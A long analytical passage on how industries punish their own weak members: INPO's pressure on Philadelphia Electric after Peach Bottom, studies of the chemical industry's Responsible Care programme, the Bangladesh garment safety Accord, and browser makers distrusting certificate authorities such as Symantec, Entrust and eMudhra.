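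Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying that management accepted full responsibility and had already hired 29 people from outside. He resigned on 3 February after INPO's criticisms became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Everett still signed as chief executive in Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), dated 12 February, but a September letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) named Joseph Paquette as chief executive. The plant returned to service in 1989.

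| Period | INPO and other utilities | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shutdown | Poor ratings, letters and private meetings | Critical report, $200,000 penalty and private meetings |
| March 1987 | No direct part | Closed the plant |
| Rest of 1987 | Told the board that head office was the problem | Criticised the recovery plan and refused an early restart |
| 1988 | Called for changes at the top and sought copies for the insurer, co-owners and NRC | Reviewed a new plan and announced fines |

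The shutdown, which only the NRC could order, gave the company its strongest reason to change. INPO's warnings had achieved little until then. Once the company needed to reopen the plant, its peers could go to its board and argue that replacing people at the plant was not enough. Austin resigned ten months after the shutdown but within days of sending Pate's letter to the NRC, which suggests that the letter mattered. His position may already have been weak, since the NRC also blamed management.

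Punishing Philadelphia Electric took only some of the other utilities' executives' time. It lost them no business, since Philadelphia Electric generally served different customers.

### A chemical code without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people who viewed the whole American chemical industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

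*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the Chemical Manufacturers Association ran its Responsible Care programme. Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce pollution, for example, but not by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

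A code like this can attract the companies it is supposed to keep out if the industry association doesn't check compliance. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a clean company and 15 to a dirty one, which has more to fear from lawsuits and campaigners. Dues are 1, and following the code costs the clean company 4 and the dirty one 30. If the association checks, the clean company joins and gains 5, while the dirty one would lose 16 and stays out. If it doesn't check, the dirty company can join, ignore the code and gain 14. The clean company can also stop following the code, which raises its gain from 5 to 9.

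Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts poor performers, and moral hazard when members make less effort after joining. Both depend on outsiders being unable to tell which members follow the code. If the public learned that membership didn't show that a company followed the code, membership would be worth less to everyone.

In this example, expelling the dirty company would make membership meaningful again, but it would not get the plant cleaned up. The company would rather lose a benefit worth 15 than spend 30 on following the code. It could keep making chemicals outside the association, whereas the owner of a reactor closed by the NRC cannot keep selling its electricity.

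### Pollution and accidents among members

King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones, and compared the total with that expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

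Larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were more likely to be members. So were companies in dirtier lines of business and those that polluted more than expected. The link between pollution and membership fits adverse selection, although members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully than others.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero, partly because few companies joined or left during the study.

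Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxic emissions over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind companies that had never signed the code.

These comparisons do not fully account for companies choosing whether to join. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

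The researchers looked for factors that affect whether a company joins the programme but don't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. This assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not hold if engineers share what they learn.

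Using this method, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant in the sample was cutting pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals about four years of cuts. They estimate that membership raised pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1 per cent.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used fewer plants, and only some of its tests showed an increase in pollution, of 7 to 9 per cent. The studies are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse.

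The findings on accidents are different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. Members' plants had serious accidents more often than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But after allowing for the kinds of company that joined, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent of those that would otherwise have happened.

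The size of this benefit is uncertain. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate rests on 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually apply.

In a presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why safety might have improved when pollution did not. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and may require little more than closer attention from managers. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not limit many of the pollutants in the data. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed those who were not following the codes. Embarrassment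 may have been enough to make executives take steps that were already profitable, but too weak to make them spend heavily for other people's benefit.

### What certification changed

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, reformed Responsible Care in the early 2000s. By October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify, according to a statement in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent third party. Criticism from researchers may have helped bring this about. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report, according to which his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

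Studies have not found that independent checks changed much, though such checks should deter companies that join only for the reputation. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the 2018 study could have missed a modest benefit.

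One possible reason is that certifiers were checking whether a company had a system for managing pollution, and a company can have one without polluting less. Certification also doesn't create a penalty larger than the loss of membership, which in the example above was too small to make the dirty company comply.

### Why the nuclear programme looks stronger

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, credits the programme with helping to transform nuclear safety. But all the nuclear operators came under INPO at about the same time, so there were no similar American plants outside it to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemicals instead. Researchers have also judged INPO mainly on safety and Responsible Care mainly on pollution. If the more favourable accident estimates are right, Responsible Care did reasonably well at improving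 safety, which is what INPO was set up to do.

King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer members. A small membership makes it easier for chief executives to know one another's records, and gives each company a larger stake in the industry's reputation. But the difference in size doesn't explain why Responsible Care had no inspectors, since an association of about 160 large companies could have afforded them.

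Visibility is not a convincing explanation either. Well-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but outsiders who recognised a company's name could not easily tell how well it ran its plants. King and Lenox suggest that a trade association in this position can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. The nuclear industry would find this harder to do after a reactor accident.

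Local monopolies probably helped INPO more, because utilities that serve separate areas can share safety information without losing customers to a rival. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* argued that oil companies would find this harder, because they worry more about trade secrets and breaking competition law when they act together. Chemical companies also compete with one another. The lack of competition made it easier for utilities to cooperate but did not guarantee that they would, and Philadelphia Electric resisted its peers for years.

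State backing fits the events at Peach Bottom best. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a member, and they quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Chemical companies also had regulators, but breaking Responsible Care's codes did not in itself threaten a company's right to operate. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, such as regulators, independent certifiers or even the press. The later studies of certification suggest that informed outsiders are not enough if they cannot impose serious penalties.

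Offshore oil drilling is a useful third case because its companies also depended on government permission and shared a reputation. The oil spill commission wrote that the industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Despite these pressures, the industry did not create an equivalent of INPO. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the industry's safety standards while lobbying against stricter regulation. Industry officials told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could easily meet. The government then copied many of them into its own rules.

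INPO leaves lobbying to other organisations, so it has less reason to set standards that suit its weakest members. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that Pate and Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, explained INPO's system to the commission in August 2010. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it might recommend a similar body for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

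## Clothing brands and unsafe factories in Bangladesh

Clothing brands can punish an unsafe factory by taking their business elsewhere, which other utilities could not do to Philadelphia Electric because they bought nothing from it. In April 2013, Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka with several garment factories inside. The collapse killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord, which now oversees the safety scheme that followed.

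Three weeks later, brands and unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, in which the brands promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. This promise is a group boycott written into a contract, and whether it is legal depends on competition law. The WSR Network (2017), which promotes such agreements, counted 43 companies and 10 labour organisations at the launch.

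Factory workers bore the risk of unsafe buildings. A brand whose shirts came from a safe building lost nothing when Rana Plaza collapsed, and it had little reason of its own to care whether other factory owners fixed their fire doors. One buyer acting alone also has limited power. IKEA, which stays outside the scheme, audits suppliers against its own code and may drop one for repeated or serious violations, according to the trade publication Just Style. But a factory that loses IKEA can keep its other customers.

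### From inspection to exclusion

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) on its face requires each brand to drop only its own failing suppliers, but the procedure for carrying it out bars an excluded factory from working for any signatory, including brands that have never ordered from it.

Engineers who work for neither the brands, the unions nor the factories inspect each building and publish what they find. The factory then agrees a repair plan with deadlines. If it falls behind, it enters a process of three stages. The table follows the version that the RMG Sustainability Council (2022), the local body that now runs the inspections, adopted in December 2022. (RMG stands for ready-made garments.)

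| Stage | What the factory has done | What happens | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed a repair deadline, refused entry to engineers or ignored a safety complaint | It gets a warning letter, with copies to its buyers, and must respond within five days | Engineers confirm the repairs |
| 2 | Missed the deadlines in the letter | It must meet its buyers and agree a dated action plan | Engineers confirm the repairs behind the warnings |
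| 3 | Missed the deadlines in the plan | All signatories must stop buying, and government inspectors take over monitoring | The procedure gives none |

The council also tells the workers that their factory is unsafe and works with the brands and unions to try to find them jobs at safer ones.

Brands stop buying from a factory because it refuses to make repairs, not simply because it is dangerous. If they had dropped every dangerous factory, they would have had almost no suppliers left. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that 97 per cent of the factories lacked safe exits in 2013 because their gates could be locked or folded shut. By March 2018, 96.5 per cent of factories had dealt with the problem. The rule also makes a breach fairly easy to prove, since an engineer can see that a gate is still there after the deadline without having to decide why.

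The International Accord asks brands to keep buying from a factory, or even buy more, until it reaches the third stage (*Signatory Monitoring Report*, 2024). A brand that leaves sooner loses its influence over the owner and leaves him with less money for repairs, while the workers stay in the same building. Under the current agreement, International Accord (2023), a brand also remains responsible for a factory for 18 months after it stops ordering, so it can't escape its duties by quietly moving its orders.

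### How many factories repaired and how many were excluded

By September 2023, 945 factories had entered the warning process, according to the monitoring report.

| Position in September 2023 | Factories |
|---|---|
| Cleared after repairs | 391 |
| Under a first warning | 227 |
| Under a second warning | 103 |
| Excluded | 224 |

Of the 330 factories under warning, 210 had been stuck at the same stage for more than a year. Some had good reasons, such as a pending move to a new building. But according to the report, most brands left it to the council to follow up with their suppliers, although factories responded well when brands got involved. This is a mild form of second-order free riding, and it persists even though every brand has signed a contract to take part.

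The scheme excluded five more factories in the quarter to December 2023 (International Accord, 2024). By then it had excluded roughly one in twelve of the 2,732 factories it had inspected, or scheduled for inspection, since 2013.

Engineers had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories covered at the end of June 2026 and had confirmed repairs to 81 per cent of those hazards, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council's *Monthly Report June 2025* (2025) shows that, a year earlier, only 646 of the 1,875 factories then covered had a letter recognising that they had completed all the repairs from their first inspection. The threat of exclusion seems to have persuaded most owners to do most of the work, though the brands' money and the engineers' advice must have helped.

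### Who pays for the repairs

Factory owners objected that the brands wanted expensive repairs, such as sprinkler systems, while still pressing them for lower prices. An owner has to pay for these repairs before he earns anything more from his customers.

The contract requires brands to negotiate terms that make the repairs affordable, whether through prices, loans or direct payment. In 2013 the brands also promised to keep up their orders from their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remained viable. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013), labour groups estimated that factories could pay for the improvements if buyers paid them about 3 per cent more. On a shirt that a factory sells for $5, that is 15 cents.

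The outcomes of factories' requests for financial help partly support the owners' case. The monitoring report lists 191 requests up to September 2023. In 37 cases the brands provided adequate terms, and in 41 the factory eventually covered the cost itself. The scheme dismissed 61 requests, and 43 lapsed because the factory had closed, moved or become ineligible. The remaining nine were unresolved. A separate repair fund dealt with 21 more cases.

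Brands were usually willing to promise larger orders, but few would lend money or pay in advance. In one of the better cases, a brand opened a $40,000 letter of credit (a bank's promise of payment) that covered nearly half the cost of a fire-hose pipe system.

The brands also have a free-riding problem. If five of them buy from the same factory and one pays for the sprinklers, the other four get a safer supplier for nothing. The scheme appoints a lead brand for each factory to coordinate the buyers, but each brand can still hope that another will pay.

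### Taking a brand to arbitration

The unions can enforce the contract against the brands. A complaint goes first to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Either side can appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the arbitrators' decision.

This makes organisations that represent the people at risk responsible for punishing a brand. Garment workers aren't customers who can take their business away from a brand, but their unions can demand that it keep its promises. Unlike a rival brand, a union also doesn't lose a supplier when it brings a case.

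The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes two cases in which the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI used this power. They brought the first case in July 2016 and the second, against a different brand, that October. In September 2017 the tribunal decided that it could hear both, but ordered that the brands' names stay secret. The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, before the hearing planned for March.

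The unions had argued that the second brand failed to make its suppliers fix hazards quickly enough. According to IndustriALL, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting the unions' work on pay and conditions. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 a factory, less than many sprinkler systems cost. IndustriALL reported in *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) that the two brands together had paid more than $2.3 million for repairs when the cases closed in July 2018.

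Both brands settled, so the tribunal never ruled on whether either had broken the contract. But the cases showed that a brand could not simply ignore a complaint. Keeping the brands' names secret protected them from embarrassment, since shoppers could not tell which companies to avoid. Other companies could still learn what a breach might cost.

### The Alliance

Many North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the Accord. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which ran for about five years. The Alliance's demands of factories were similar to the Accord's. Engineers inspected the factories, and any factory that would not make repairs lost the business of every member.

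The Alliance required less of retailers than the Accord did. No union was a party to the Alliance, so none could take Walmart to arbitration for neglecting its suppliers. Alliance members offered factories loans but did not accept the Accord's general duty to make repairs affordable.

When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs and that it had suspended more than 170 factories. The Accord, which covered more factories, had excluded 124 by September of that year. The two schemes shared many factories and counted repairs differently, so these figures cannot show which did better. They suggest that a coalition can put serious pressure on factories without giving unions the power to sue its members. Arbitration matters more when brands neglect their own duties, and the Alliance gave workers no comparable way to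 challenge such neglect.

### Factory owners gain a share of control

Until May 2019, excluding one factory also excluded every other factory with the same owner, a form of collective liability. Suppose an owner saves 200 by not installing sprinklers in a factory, and buyers outside the Accord would pay him 15 a year less for its output. With a discount factor of 0.9, exclusion would cost him 135 in present value, so he doesn't install them. If he also owns three similar factories that already have sprinklers, all four would lose their Accord buyers, which would cost him 540, so he installs the missing sprinklers.

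Some excluded factory owners went to court. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by three labour rights groups, describes how a 2018 court case and government threats pressured the Accord to hand over its work in Bangladesh. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and inspections. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the power on the council's board, whereas owners had no vote in the Accord.

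The owners' main trade association also got rid of the automatic rule against sister factories. In return, it promised to withdraw an excluded factory's customs permit, which lets the factory import cloth free of duty for export orders. Losing the permit should have been a harsher penalty, because few factories that rely on imported cloth can afford to export without it, even to buyers outside the Accord. If the association did not act within four weeks, the brands were supposed to drop the owner's other factories after all.

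According to the memo, withdrawing a permit took more than 13 months on average, and the council never applied the rule against sister factories. Of the 57 factories it had excluded by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting after the 60 days that the groups allowed for orders already on their way. At least 13 were shipping to Accord brands, and some deliveries to those brands came more than a year after the exclusion. Some Hansa merchants had similarly kept trading with Flanders during an embargo.

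Exclusions also fell, from 24 in 2021 to 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. A fall would be expected as more factories finish their repairs, but the council had also introduced a grace period for cooperative factories that had fixed at least 90 per cent of the hazards found at their first inspection, even if the rest included a missing fire alarm. Minutes of its March 2023 board meeting, quoted in the memo, record that "it is much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now". The groups are campaigning to reduce the owners' power, so they have a reason to stress the council's failures, but the shipping records are hard to dismiss.

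Their complaint about boilers has since weakened somewhat. In December 2024 the council had not completed inspections at 1,211 of the 1,476 factories with boilers. By June 2026 it had inspected boilers at 1,302 factories and found critical faults in 641 boilers. About half were repaired and the rest were shut down, some only temporarily. Engineers had confirmed repairs to just 13 per cent of all the boiler hazards they had found, although factories said they had fixed far more.

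### Renewing the agreement

The contract binds a brand only for a fixed term, so brands and unions have renewed it several times. They replaced the original Accord in 2018 and signed the first International Accord in 2021. The present version dates from November 2023. Its first term ends on 31 December 2026, after which it renews automatically for three years unless one side gives notice. It also covers Pakistan, where a separate programme began in 2023. In September 2026 the scheme reached 300 brands, its most so far.

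The International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026) explains that a brand must sign this framework and at least one of the two country agreements. A brand can therefore leave one country's programme and stay in the other. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* reports that four brands with suppliers in Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not sign the renewed Pakistan agreement. Campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London on the anniversary of the Rana Plaza collapse, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026). Although the contract can require brands to boycott a factory, it doesn't require them to take any such action against a brand that leaves.

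Brands in Bangladesh will soon have the same choice. The Bangladesh agreement, which covered 246 brands and 2.8 million workers in August 2026, expires at the end of that year. TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reported that the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

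## Browser makers and failing certificate authorities

Browser makers can exclude a certificate authority more reliably than clothing brands can exclude a factory, because a software update can stop almost every copy of a browser from accepting the authority's certificates. Some clothing brands kept receiving goods from factories they had promised to drop.

Certificate authorities, the companies that browser makers exclude, confirm the identity of websites. A person who logs in to a bank over a café's Wi-Fi needs to know that the connection leads to the bank and not to a thief who has intercepted it. The bank gets a certificate, a digital file that links its web address to the bank's secret key. The authority checks that the bank controls the address, then signs the file in a way that nobody else should be able to copy.

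Each browser relies on a root store, a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a guide by the hosting company ITLDC, explains that the browser follows a chain of signatures from the website's certificate to a root certificate on this list. If no chain leads there, the visitor sees a warning instead of the website. Few businesses would pay for a certificate that drives visitors away, so an authority will struggle to sell certificates once a major browser drops it.

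Any authority on the list can normally vouch for any website. A mistake at one authority therefore endangers people who use websites that have never been its customers (Hindustan Times, *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security*). The authority's customers may have no complaint, since their certificates work. Most of the people at risk are not customers, so they have no business to withdraw.

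### Who sets the rules and who enforces them

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to these rules.

The companies that maintain the lists of trusted authorities, chiefly Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, decide whether to remove an authority, and each can add rules of its own. The forum does not remove anyone, as DigiCert, itself an authority, tells its customers. Google keeps an authority only if the authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, and it reserves the right to act "at its sole discretion".

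Authorities have to disclose their failures, and much of the discussion takes place on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Mistakes are common. In a report to the forum, Mozilla (2024) listed audit problems, outdated lists of cancelled certificates and wrongly issued certificates at more than a dozen authorities, including Google's own, Google Trust Services. Removing every authority that makes a mistake would break much of the web, so browser makers usually act on repeated failures and poor responses.

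### Symantec and the problem of size

In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to suspicious certificates from Symantec, which ran several well-known certificate authorities. Böck (2017), in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, reported that Symantec had issued certificates for web addresses whose owners had not asked for them. Investigators found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes this as part of a pattern that had lasted several years.

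In March, Google first proposed reducing the maximum age of Symantec certificates that Chrome would accept from 33 months to nine over several releases, rather than removing Symantec at once, according to Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). After a long public debate, Google settled on a different timetable in July. Symantec chose DigiCert to issue its certificates and then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business.

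| Date | What Chrome stopped accepting |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | New certificates from Symantec's old systems |
| April 2018 | Certificates that Symantec issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Nearly all remaining certificates from the old systems |

A website that renewed its certificate through Symantec's old systems before December 2017 had to replace it again before October 2018. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that websites would stop working in major browsers if they did not replace their certificates.

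A browser maker might prefer to go slowly when removing a certificate authority would break many websites. Suppose that keeping a careless authority on the list causes 10 units of expected harm to the browser maker's users and reputation. Suppose also that each 1 per cent of websites that stop working causes the browser maker 2 units of harm, because users complain or switch browsers. Removing an authority that serves 1 per cent of websites causes only 2 units of harm, so the browser maker removes it at once. Removing one that serves 20 per cent would cause 40, so the browser maker keeps it.

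With enough notice, nine in ten of the large authority's customers might replace their certificates in time. Only 2 per cent of websites would then fail, causing a harm of 4. Even if a quarter of the original risk of 10 remained during the notice period, it would add only 2.5, for a total of 6.5. Browser makers can therefore credibly threaten a phased removal of an authority that is too large to remove overnight.

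Advance notice also softens the penalty, because the owner has time to sell the business while it still has customers. If those customers move to another large authority, that authority becomes harder to remove. Google's policy may reduce this problem. From March 2027, authorities must be able to issue and renew every type of website certificate automatically, which should make it easier for websites to switch.

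### Entrust and its broken promises

The Entrust case began with a much smaller fault, which did not help anyone impersonate a website. In early 2024, after an outside alert, Entrust found that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*.

Entrust deliberately kept issuing faulty certificates and was slow to fix the problem. In May, Mozilla wrote publicly that the incidents had been relatively minor at first but that Entrust's poor response had made them substantially worse. It asked the company to report what had gone wrong and how it would improve.

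Google announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla announced a similar decision on 31 July. According to Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates*, Mozilla had concluded that Entrust's latest promises were not meaningfully different from those Entrust had made in 2020 and then broken.

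Entrust said in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it was disappointed. It blamed a misreading of the rules and said that its attempt to fix the problem had caused further errors unrelated to security. This is a reasonable defence of the original fault, but not of the decision to keep issuing faulty certificates. An authority that is slow to replace certificates when little is at stake may also be slow after a thief has copied a key. The cotton trade similarly names firms for refusing to arbitrate, not for shipping the wrong cotton.

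Chrome rejected only certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox rejected only those issued after 30 November. Chrome takes the date from timestamps supplied by public certificate logs, so an authority cannot get round the rule simply by backdating a certificate. Websites could keep using their existing certificates until those expired.

Some websites were still likely to be disrupted. Many programs other than browsers use Mozilla's list, and Ayer warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that some of them copy it without the date limit. Those programs must either accept new Entrust certificates or reject the old ones too.

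Entrust kept some of its customers by selling them certificates issued by another authority, SSL.com, according to Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*. Sectigo, a rival, acquired Entrust's public certificate business at the beginning of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

### Emergency removals

A phased removal does not protect users when criminals can already forge certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created certificates for Google, Microsoft and other companies. Investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates, but DigiNotar's records were too poor to establish the exact total. Mozilla therefore could not safely accept DigiNotar's old certificates and reject only new ones. Mozilla's *Beware of Applications Misusing Root Stores* (2021) reported that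 Mozilla's list still marked DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted.

The most recent emergency involved eMudhra, an Indian authority. On 17 October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne found that eight of its signing certificates had very weak secret keys. Each key should have been a random number of about 116 digits, but one was the number 4. Anyone could have used one of the six keys meant for websites to forge a certificate for any site.

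Wayne proved access to the keys by signing a short message with each one, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) includes the signatures and instructions that let anyone check them. Google and Mozilla blocked the eight certificates the same day.

No evidence has emerged that anyone misused the keys, but the flaw lasted about 18 months and went undetected through two rounds of audits. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, eMudhra noted that the Baseline Requirements did not call for a test that would have caught it. An authority can apparently pass its audits while making an elementary mistake that no rule covers.

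Five days after the report, eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. The business brought in only about 1 per cent of eMudhra's revenue, yet the company's shares had fallen 40 per cent in two days, according to *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026). Investors presumably feared that the damage would spread to its other services. The company estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. Mozilla's public case file, *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that Indian government websites would not load.

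### Why browser makers act when nobody has harmed them

Browser makers acted against Entrust and eMudhra to protect their users, who might lose money or private messages to a forged website and blame the browser for accepting it. They did not have to suffer a loss first. Like a merchant who refuses to hire a known cheat, each browser maker was reducing a risk to its own business.

This also limits second-order free riding. If Google drops an authority from Chrome, Firefox users are still exposed, at least until the authority goes out of business. Mozilla therefore cannot leave the punishment to Google.

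It is easier to let others find the faults. Mozilla calls maintaining a list of trusted authorities a costly, continuing responsibility, yet many Linux systems use its list without doing that work. Researchers such as Wayne also do some of the checking. Rival authorities have a more selfish reason to help, because they can win the customers of an authority that is removed from the list. After Google's decision on Entrust, DigiCert's presentation *Entrust situation*, with slides by Rowley and Trzupek, covered what affected websites should do.

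Removing a certificate authority does little harm to a browser maker when websites can buy the same product elsewhere, and browsers and operating systems accept several dozen authorities. Much of the burden falls on website operators, who did nothing wrong but have to find and install new certificates. The authority loses access to nearly all the visitors its customers want to reach.

### Separate decisions from the same evidence

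Browser makers can reach similar decisions without an agreement to do so, because they read the same incident reports and compare them with the same written rules. The public record therefore partly serves as Hadfield and Weingast's classifying institution, but each browser maker still has to decide for itself how serious a breach is.

All four browser makers blocked the eight eMudhra certificates within days, but by November they had chosen different penalties for the company's other certificates.

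| Browser maker | Blocked the eight certificates | Treatment of eMudhra's older certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 October | Let them expire |
| Mozilla | 17 October | Let them expire |
| Apple | 19 October | End trust in all of them on 30 November |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Remove all ten remaining root certificates from 16 November |

Browser makers also disagreed in 2025, when Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Apple had already stopped trusting one of Netlock's root certificates in November 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025). But Safari and Edge kept accepting Chunghwa's certificates, Focus Taiwan reported.

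The Symantec case looks more like a joint decision. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, attributes the removal to a consensus among browser makers. They had discussed the evidence and the timetable in public, which makes it hard to distinguish independent judgement from agreement, a distinction that matters in competition law.

### How much depends on Chrome

Rowley and Trzupek put Chrome's share of the browser market at about 65 per cent in 2024. Once Google had decided to reject new Entrust certificates, most visitors to an online shop that kept buying them would have seen a warning. Mozilla's decision a month later added to the pressure, but Entrust's customers already needed another supplier.

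A smaller browser can have a similar effect if certificates are cheap to replace. Suppose a shop earns 1,000 a month from its website and 3 per cent of its customers use this browser. If they all leave when they see the warning, the shop loses 30 a month. It would rather pay 20 once for a new certificate, even if every other browser still accepts the old one.

The smaller browser takes a bigger risk, though. If many shops are slow to respond, its users may decide it is broken and install Chrome, where the same websites still work. Google risks less because its users are less likely to find that other browsers work better. Mozilla still sometimes moves first. It acted against two other authorities, WoSign and StartCom, in October 2016, and Chrome followed in March 2017, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*.

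Google's control also has technical limits. Apple does not let Chrome use Google's list of trusted authorities on iPhones, and payment terminals, routers and other devices may keep trusting an authority long after browsers have dropped it. Browser makers are powerful gatekeepers because websites need their software to reach visitors, much as AI developers need what cloud and chip suppliers provide.

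### No independent appeal

An authority can argue its case on the public forums, and Entrust could submit a plan before Mozilla decided. But the browser maker that judges the plan also carries out any removal, and no independent body can overrule it. Google has a further conflict of interest because Google Trust Services competes with some of the authorities it judges. The public record makes it harder to invent a breach, but it doesn't show whether removal is a fair response to a real one.

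Chunghwa said it had recently made the changes Google wanted and now complied fully, and a Taiwanese official insisted that the dispute had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Google had concluded that Chunghwa's record of failures and missed commitments no longer justified trust. Both companies could be right, since Chunghwa could comply now and still have a poor record. An independent panel could have considered whether the recent improvement was enough.

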